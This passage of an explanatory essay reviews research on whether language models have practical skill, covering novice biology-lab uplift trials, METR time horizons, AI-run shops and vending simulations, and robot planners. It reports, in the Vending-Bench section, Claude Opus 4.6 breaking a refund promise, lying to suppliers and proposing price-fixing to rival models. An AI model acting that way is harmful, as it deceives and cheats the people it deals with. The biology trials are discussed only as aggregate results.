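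Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, making them about three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models also beat the experts on a similar test about human pathogens, by 41.3 per cent to 31.0, but lost to them on one about molecular biology, by 25.3 to 32.5.

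The experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices could take an hour and a half. The extra time favored the novices, though few beginners could make up for a virologist's training with another hour on the internet.

The novices' own contribution is harder to judge. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2 per cent, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult it and other models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Novices did add something on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where they scored 27.8 per cent with models and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent.

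In one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the key scientific paper. The models' advantage disappeared, and novices without models scored slightly higher than those with them (58 per cent against 53). The researchers suggest that the paper had already supplied what a model would otherwise have found. However, they accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

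A novice who copies a model's answer has not become a virologist, and would presumably score near 5 per cent again without the model. This hardly affects the score on a written test, but at the bench the novice has to act on the answer.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest trial of whether models help beginners at the bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work.

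All 153 participants had four hours' training in how to use language models. After random assignment, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while the other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The developers' safety filters were off, so the filters can't explain any failure of the models to help. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions.

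The staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a suitable method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors checked each sample against fixed standards, such as the proportion of cells still alive, without knowing which group it came from.

The trial had five tasks. Three of them, the core tasks, represent the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the trial used harmless materials and kept the steps separate. The table shows how many people in each group succeeded.

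| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The researchers had registered in advance that the last row would be the main result. The group with models did slightly worse on that measure, though it did better on four of the five tasks.

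### What nine successes can establish

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The usual way to compare the groups is to divide one success rate by the other:

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean the models made no difference. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, which would have seemed to favour the models.

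The 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The method for calculating it captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. Here the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the tasks proved much harder. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

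The trial is still strong evidence against an improvement of 20 percentage points, which would have worried anyone concerned about amateurs making dangerous viruses. The planners expected about 31 people in the model group to finish, and four did.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive. Among all participants, the difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of those without, and this difference was significant. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. However, the researchers tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, so one significant result could be due to chance.

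### Pooling the five tasks

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. They allowed for differences in skill between people and in difficulty between tasks. They also assumed that the tasks had something in common, so that a benefit in cell culture made a benefit in the other tasks somewhat more likely.

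For the three core tasks together, the statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with a 95 per cent range from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78 per cent probability that AI helped at all. For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The raw ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, but the estimate was above 1 because the calculation drew on hundreds of results from separate tasks, most of which tended to favour AI, and gave less weight to the nine people who finished.

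The estimated benefit is small in absolute terms. If seven novices in 100 would finish with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.32 means about nine would finish with models. Even the top of the range would raise the number to about 16.

The estimate depends on how much the tasks have in common. If models explain cell care well but plan DNA assembly badly, success at the first is weak evidence about the second. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial, which gave them more freedom to find a favourable result, though three other versions of the calculation produced similar overall estimates.

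Dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps revealed more signs of progress. For 21 of the steps, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the model group. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a task's fifth step has already passed its fourth. But they do suggest that models helped people get started, even if many then got stuck.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had pointed in the same direction with far fewer people. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one person without it. After two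 attempts, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. Laboratory analysis found the protein in three samples from the o1 group and two from the other group.

With only five people in each group, even the larger gap could easily be due to chance. If the same seven people would have finished in either group, dividing the ten at random would put at least four of them in the model group half the time. The staff also helped people who were stuck, so the success rates are not those of novices working alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a trial run and regard its observations of people at work as equally important.

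In an earlier version of the test, volunteers used a model that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A biologist would have ignored the instruction, but it confused the volunteers. Volunteers who later used o1 did not have this problem, though some complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

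The Active Site results for individual tasks do not fit well with many readers' conclusion that the novices failed for lack of tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. The model group did worse than the internet-only group only in assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is in choosing the right pieces and a suitable way to join them. Participants can do this entirely on a computer, before any bench work.

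Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 77 people in the model group as asking for the right pieces of DNA. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found from the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks that many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces, and had then used those. Because only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed, the original count had made it look as if most had failed at the bench.

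By the new count, 29 of the 77 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded and 17 failed to carry out the plan. The models contributed to the poor plans by often giving wrong advice about this choice.

The 41 per cent figure may be too high for novices in general, because the people who found a good plan were probably also more careful at the bench. Even at 41 per cent, 17 people might still have failed with better advice of this kind. After the reanalysis, missing hand skills therefore explain less of the result, but they still explain some of it.

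A simpler explanation for the success with cell culture may be that participants could get step-by-step instructions from a model or a website, then repeat the work for weeks and see each time whether the cells lived. Seeing cells die served as the criticism that Ryle thought pupils need. A novice assembling DNA from a bad plan could practise just as hard without getting any closer to succeeding.

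Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how steadily someone holds a pipette or what a healthy dish looks like, which a written answer can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

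### Whose competence the trial measured

The Active Site trial tested whether a model's advice could make another person competent at the bench, not whether a model could carry out an experiment itself. The outcome depends on both the quality of the advice and how the person uses it. The METR account, by someone who worked on the trial, makes the same point and adds that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For instance, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose the failure.

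Even in a single wrong answer, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the user's. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did badly on poorly written questions. A biologist would have known which information to supply, and might have got correct advice from the same model. In the medical-advice experiment, too, people often left out information the chatbot needed. Using the models more was not enough to solve the problem, since participants who did so were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

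Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also be unable to recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question. If so, the same model should help a trained biologist more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise says that the benefit may depend on what users already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields. This fits Pavese's account of practical knowledge, in which instructions help only people who can already perform the elementary steps.

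The trial would have been more informative with a third group that exchanged typed messages and pictures with a human virologist instead of a model. If that group had also done badly, the main problem would have been written advice or the beginners themselves, and even a perfect model might not have helped much. If it had done well, the main problem would have been the models of 2025.

### A model's ideas in experts' hands

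OpenAI tried the opposite arrangement, in which experts worked at the bench and the model supplied the ideas. Its *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, on a standard procedure for copying DNA. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes to the procedure, scientists carried them out, and the model used their results to suggest more. After several rounds, the procedure was 79 times as efficient as at the start.

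This is much better evidence of practical judgement than a written test score, because the model had to propose changes that worked, whether or not any virologist would have agreed with them beforehand. It also received the kind of feedback that helps human researchers, since it could see when a result was disappointing and try something else.

The figure of 79 compares the new procedure with the old one, so it does not show how much the scientists could have improved the old procedure without GPT-5 in the same number of rounds. The scientists, not GPT-5, had to keep a steady hand and notice when a sample looked odd. They did this so reliably that a poor result usually meant a poor idea. In the Active Site trial, a poor result might have meant that the advice was wrong, or that the novice had misunderstood it or contaminated the dish.

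The results of the two experiments are consistent. In 2025 a model could suggest useful ideas to skilled people who tested them and reported back, while models of the same period gave beginners at most a modest advantage. The Active Site participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28.

### What newer models can do

Neither the Active Site trial nor the Los Alamos pilot tested a 2026 model. Such trials are slow compared with the pace of AI development. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the transcripts, and expect that a new trial could show a larger benefit.

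For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the result of the 2025 trial to predict it. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the model group would finish the core tasks, but only 5 per cent did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 16 per cent. There were only 17 virologists, so their error may be partly chance, but practitioners may well forget how much a beginner has to learn. After hearing the result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026.

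Researchers have also built written tests that are closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the images that scientists select for their papers are tidier than most of what they see. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes a test based on changes that scientists actually made to get published methods working in their own laboratories. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored highest on this test, with 59.2 per cent. Benchling sells software to laboratories and wrote the test itself, but it chose its material well, since published methods tend to leave out these adjustments.

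Choosing the next experiment seems to be harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, a model received everything the laboratory knew at the time and had to say what to do next. The researchers marked its answer against 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory had decided. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent, plus or minus about seven or eight percentage points. The other three models met between 18 and 30 per cent.

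The laboratory's decision was not necessarily the best one, so a model could lose points for proposing something better. Opus 5.5 had beaten human experts in TasteVal, where it was judged on results and saw the outcome of each experiment before choosing the next. In LabBench it had to decide from the existing records. The fairest way to mark the models would have been to run the experiments they proposed, but nobody did.

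Reilly and colleagues found that the models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that a model had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint in passing, but a novice working alone with the model would not know that it needed one.

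## Software, a shop and robots: models that do the work themselves

In the biology trials, people carried out the models' suggestions, so a failure could be due to bad advice or to the person's lack of practice. Developers also let models do the work themselves, by giving them a computer to program, a shop's bank account or a robot's controls. These jobs differ in how much of the work is text. A programmer produces text, while a shopkeeper can decide and negotiate in writing but makes a profit that depends on what customers want and what suppliers charge, and a robot has to move physically to do its job.

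### Programs that a computer can test

Models are trained on far more text about programming than any programmer has read. It includes finished programs, manuals and long discussions in which some people post broken code and others fix it. Models have also practised by writing programs and getting feedback, during training, on whether those programs pass automated tests.

The practice probably accounts for much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have sought improvement and a computer can check the answers. Progress has not sped up in the same way on another measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent feedback training has not focused on working without tools, though it has only about a year of earlier results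 for comparison. A model's success at programming therefore tells us little about what it could have learned from reading alone.

METR, which reported on the Active Site trial, measures how difficult a programming task a model can complete by timing people on the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure, called the 50 per cent time horizon. It is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

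METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In a simplified form, the curve is

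p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the chance reaches 80 per cent only when a task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can keep working, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

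In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply them by ten in a year.

The doubling time is more certain than the number of hours. METR's original calculation treats the average human time for each task as exact and ignores people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied these assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either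 direction, so 27 hours could really be anything from about 12 to 62.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take people two minutes, but beyond half an hour the difficulty rose steadily. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

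A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A person who can do one two-hour job in a trade can usually do most of the others, so an employer can learn a lot from one piece of work. An employer who tried GPT-5 on a few jobs from the first third could have wrongly concluded that it had mastered the trade.

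### Uneven skill within one job

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR compares them to work given to a new employee or a freelance contractor, because the people and models attempting them don't know the project beforehand. Most jobs also depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a particular system and tacit knowledge. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

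OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents, models that use tools over many steps, completed tasks without human help in the daily work of the company's own researchers between 1 August and 18 October. The estimated rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users.

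Distance from text can't explain this gap, because an agent does both jobs entirely on a computer. Monitoring may be easier because many problems produce familiar signs, such as a number that suddenly jumps. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and some mistakes may appear only when many people use it at once. A human engineer trusted to write that code could almost certainly monitor a training run too, but we can't assume that a model with some of an engineer's skills has the rest.

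Udinmwen (2026) says in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed 75 per cent of the coding tasks. That is too strong, because OpenAI counted work as successful only if agents completed it without intervention. If an agent wrote most of a program and an engineer then corrected one line, the work would not have counted.

OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long it thought a person would need for each. The table gives the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

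| Estimated human time | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the increase does not measure the models' improvement alone. The agents improved more than the table suggests if researchers came to trust them with harder work, and less if researchers learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

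These agents complete about half of tasks that take two to four hours, while METR's best figure is 27 hours. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, extrapolations from METR's tests give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

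The comparison is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as three days of a researcher's work. But OpenAI's estimates are for research by its own staff, who know the systems, whereas METR times people who are new to the problem. A repair that takes an experienced engineer three hours might take a newcomer several days, mostly spent learning how the system works. Part of the gap that Naam found may therefore come from how well the people knew the systems rather than from the models.

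Models also do worse when no program can check the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving, and METR rates the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

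### Claude keeps a shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the model chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers on the web and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, restocked the shop.

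The shop that Claude ran lost money. Claude had presumably read a great deal about retail, but Anthropic had not trained it specifically to run a shop. The same model was among the best models at programming, with a time horizon of about an hour.

Many of the mistakes were basic. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also charged $3 for a can of cola that employees could take free from a nearby fridge, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

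Claude also gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claude agreed that it made little sense and announced a plan to end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It could evidently discuss discounts sensibly, so a verbal test on pricing would have been a misleading guide to how it would run the shop.

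Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful was partly to blame, because a helpful assistant tends to say yes when someone asks for a discount. If so, Claude lacked feedback on shopkeeping, and the large amount of feedback it had received on being an assistant had taught it the wrong habit for running a shop.

The business did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They had better tools, including a system for tracking customers and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

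Several things had changed together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making the shopkeeper follow procedures. Before it quoted a price or a delivery date, it now had to look up the product and check both. Prices rose and promised waits got longer, but they were more realistic. Ryle's chess pupil knew maxims but couldn't tell when each one applied. The shopkeeper largely avoids that problem because it has to check before every quotation, so it doesn't need to judge when a check is called for.

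Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic appointed another model as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined about money, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It shared the shopkeeper's weakness, perhaps because their training was similar. Both models also supported a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned trade in onion futures since 1958. Their training text probably included the law, but nothing in the conversation had prompted them to recall it.

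### A simulated vending machine

Testing models in a real shop is slow, and conditions change from week to week, so Andon Labs built a simulated vending business in which researchers can start many models from the same position. Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe it in *Vending-Bench*. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It orders goods by email, waits for them to arrive, stocks the machine and sets prices, while the program calculates what customers buy. No single step is difficult, but the model has to keep making sensible decisions for months of simulated time.

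Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, while the one person who tried the simulation finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and a shopkeeper who occasionally ruins the business is not competent, even with a good average. The person had only one run, and so fewer chances to do badly.

The disastrous runs often began with a small error. In one, Claude assumed that a delivery had arrived, where a human shopkeeper would have checked, and tried to stock the machine with goods it did not yet have. It then decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Claude treated the charges as theft and wrote to the FBI.

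The models seem to have broken down because they were bad at recovering from mistakes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when a model's memory for earlier messages filled up.

Later models were much steadier. In a second version of the simulation, which lasts a year and again starts with $500, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so Opus 4.6 still made only about an eighth of that. The improvement does not show that the models had learned more from reading, because developers had also been training models on long tasks with tools, and they seldom disclose which tasks.

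Opus 4.6 earned some of its money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. It lied to suppliers to get better prices, and when it competed with other models, it proposed that they fix prices. This is less surprising given that Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. But shopkeepers share standards for honest dealing as well as for profit. The final balance measures only profit, so a performance test can also give a high score to someone who carries out a practice badly.

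### Stating the right strategy and acting otherwise

Claude's return to the discounts is an example of what researchers call the knowing-doing gap. The shop is a poor place to study this gap because the best decision is often unclear. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a simpler task in which they could calculate the right choice.

The task resembles a row of slot machines that pay out at different average rates. A player who always chooses the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one. A standard rule, called the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for machines the player has seldom tried. In a common version, each machine's score is

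average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of plays so far, and n is the number of plays on the machine being scored. Suppose machine A has paid an average of 0.6 over eight plays and machine B an average of 0.5 over two. With t = 10, A scores about 1.36 and B about 2.02, so the player should choose B, even though A has paid more on average.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, to write out this reasoning and then choose. The largest of these models reasoned correctly 87 per cent of the time. But when its reasoning was correct, it chose the best action only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the greedy action, the one that had given the best results so far.

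This is close to an experimental version of Ryle's chess pupil. The model had the maxim and worked out what the maxim required in the case at hand, but then did something else. If only its reasoning had been marked, the model would have scored 87 per cent.

Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap by letting the models play and training them on the reasoning and choices that led to high payouts. The models then tried more of the machines and were less greedy. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the smallest model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. This training used the results of the model's own moves and no new books about the game.

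The Gemma 2 models date from 2024 and are tiny compared with current ones, so we can infer little about a model of late 2026 from the size of the gap in the experiment. But the phenomenon has not disappeared. In LabBench, the test of laboratory decisions, a one-sentence hint often showed that a 2026 model already had the knowledge it had failed to use.

### A planner and a controller

A language model produces words, but a robot's motors need precise commands many times a second, so engineers often divide the work. The language model breaks a request into steps such as "find a sponge", and a separate controller, trained to move the robot, carries out each step.

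Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind at Google, which they describe in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their planner was PaLM, a model trained only on text. A model like this may answer a request for help with a spilled drink by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that has none. The researchers therefore gave PaLM a list of skills the robot had learned and scored each one as a possible next step:

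score = P(the model would say this step next) × P(the robot would succeed at it now)

The first probability comes from the language model and the second from the robot's own training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in reach, the robot's chance of success might be 0.1 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying the two probabilities gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

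On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, the system chose a suitable sequence of steps 84 per cent of the time and carried it out successfully 74 per cent of the time. Without the robot's estimates, PaLM chose a suitable sequence 67 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the controller the full requests without a planner, it completed none.

The 67 per cent result is the closest any of these practices comes to a test of text alone. PaLM had not learned from images or robots, and the version used in the kitchen had not practised planning with feedback, though the researchers did show it example plans and restrict it to the robot's list of skills. It had learned enough about kitchens from text to choose sensible steps for most requests, but it had not learned how to close a gripper around a sponge. The controller had learned that from tens of thousands of demonstrations in which people steered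 robots by remote control. This is what we would expect from Pavese's account of practical knowledge, since the instructions worked only because the controller could already perform the elementary steps.

### Passing the butter

Later models had seen billions of images and were much better at reasoning. *Butter-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2025) tested how well they could direct a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser sensor. Someone in an office wanted butter, and the model had to find the delivery, work out which package probably contained the butter, take it to the person and wait until they had picked it up. The robot's software handled the driving, so the model only had to give commands such as "turn" or "go to this point on the map".

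The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks. People who controlled the robot with only the same commands, camera pictures and map completed 95 per cent, so the models' failures were mostly of judgement, not movement. When Claude Opus 4.1 had to identify the package with the butter, it kept turning on the spot until it was disoriented. Models also often left before the person had taken the butter, or failed to notice that the person had moved.

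Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 specifically to reason about physical space, but it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra training on questions about space evidently did not carry over to this office. All these models are more than a year old, and the test used only one robot in one setting. Still, the test is good evidence that in 2025, models that knew a lot about offices and butter could not reliably use that knowledge to run a simple errand.

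Models did better when they could turn the problem into programming. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic split eight employees with no robotics experience into two teams and asked each to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks both completed.

Claude helped most with connecting the teams' computers to the robot dog and getting data from its sensors. This is a software problem, and people had published several conflicting solutions online. The manufacturer's controller already handled walking. The comparison had only four people on each side, so it is weak evidence of how much faster Claude makes beginners in general, but it shows where Claude was most useful. A model can get a robot to do new things by writing programs for it, as long as someone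 has already built a controller that moves its legs.

### What demonstrations add

Engineers can also train a single model to be both the planner and the controller. For *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on records of people steering a robot. They wrote each movement as a short string of numbers, so the model could produce movements the same way it produces words.

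In about 6,000 trials, the new model succeeded at 62 per cent of tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model that had learned mainly from the robot demonstrations. The web-trained model could also connect an idea with an action that nobody had demonstrated for that idea. For example, when asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it picked up a rock.

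But the researchers found that reading the web had given the robot no new movements, only the ability to apply the movements from the demonstrations to many more things. A robot that had learned to pick up and push would not learn to fold a shirt just because its model had read about folding. This result fits Collins's division of tacit knowledge well. The robot could use what people have written about rocks and hammers, but the bodily part of the skill had to come from records of bodies moving, in this case robots under human control.

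Like the written records of chess games, these demonstrations contain the actions themselves rather than descriptions of them, but they are not the robot's own practice. The rock example shows that a model can use some of what it has read to choose an action in the world. It does not settle the question that divided Dreyfus and Lenat, whether a machine also needs a body to understand the word "hammer".

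### Learning from other people's mistakes

Experts seldom get into trouble, so their demonstrations rarely show how to get out of it. In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) tested whether a model learns more from watching an expert correct a novice.

They trained small models, with the same general design as language models, on records of journeys across a 20-by-20 grid. Reaching the goal earned 100 points. Each step deducted 1 point, or 20 if it led onto a hazardous square, so avoiding two hazardous squares was worth a detour of up to 37 extra steps. The simulated expert took the best route. The simulated novice's route took account of the goal's location but not the hazards. The expert took over once the novice had spent two moves in a row on hazardous squares.

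Some models learned only from experts' journeys and others only from journeys in which a novice set out and an expert stepped in when needed. Nobody told the models where the hazards were. Yu and colleagues then tested them on new journeys:

- When the direct route was safe, both kinds of model generally did well.
- When the direct route crossed hazards, models trained on experts generally avoided them, while models trained on corrections reached the goal but did not learn to stay clear.
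- When the journey began on a hazardous square, models trained on experts failed to produce a valid route. Models trained on corrections often reached the goal, sometimes by the best route.

Training on corrections made the models more robust in bad positions, but the records contained the novice's blunders as well as the expert's repairs, and the models learned to imitate both. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding markers showing whether a novice or an expert was choosing the moves. When only 500 of 100,000 journeys came from an expert alone, models trained with the markers found the best route past hazards about 30 per cent of the time, while models trained without them almost never did.

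At first, models trained on marked records failed entirely unless the researchers also put the expert's marker at the start of the test. Marking only some of the training records made the models less dependent on this marker. Corrections were more useful than separate records of novices and experts, but only when expert journeys made up 5 per cent or less of the records.

Yu and colleagues' result suggests why some written records may teach more than others, although a grid with fixed hazards is much simpler than a skilled practice and they have not yet repeated the experiment with ordinary language. On a programming forum, a beginner posts a faulty program and an expert explains how to repair it. Their names and tone often show which of them is the expert. A published laboratory method is more like an expert's journey, since it usually leaves out mistakes such as contaminated dishes. A model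 trained only on such methods might describe the right procedure but respond poorly after a mistake, as Claude did when its delivery did not arrive.

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a similar method for robots, called Recap. The robot first learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task itself, and a person takes the controls when it is about to go wrong. Software labels each action good or bad depending on whether it turned out better or worse than expected, and labels the person's corrections good. The model trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot later does the task at work, the model receives the "good" label as an input, which steers it towards actions of that kind.

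On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour. The robots had learned from their own attempts as well as from people's corrections, so the result does not show how much the corrections contributed.

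## Which tests would show understanding of a practice

Testing a model in a shop or on a robot is slow and expensive, and researchers seldom do it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. About 38 per cent took at least some of their questions from human examinations or other existing material. Much of what people believe about models therefore depends on whether an examination that is valid for people is also valid for models.

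### Why examinations work for people

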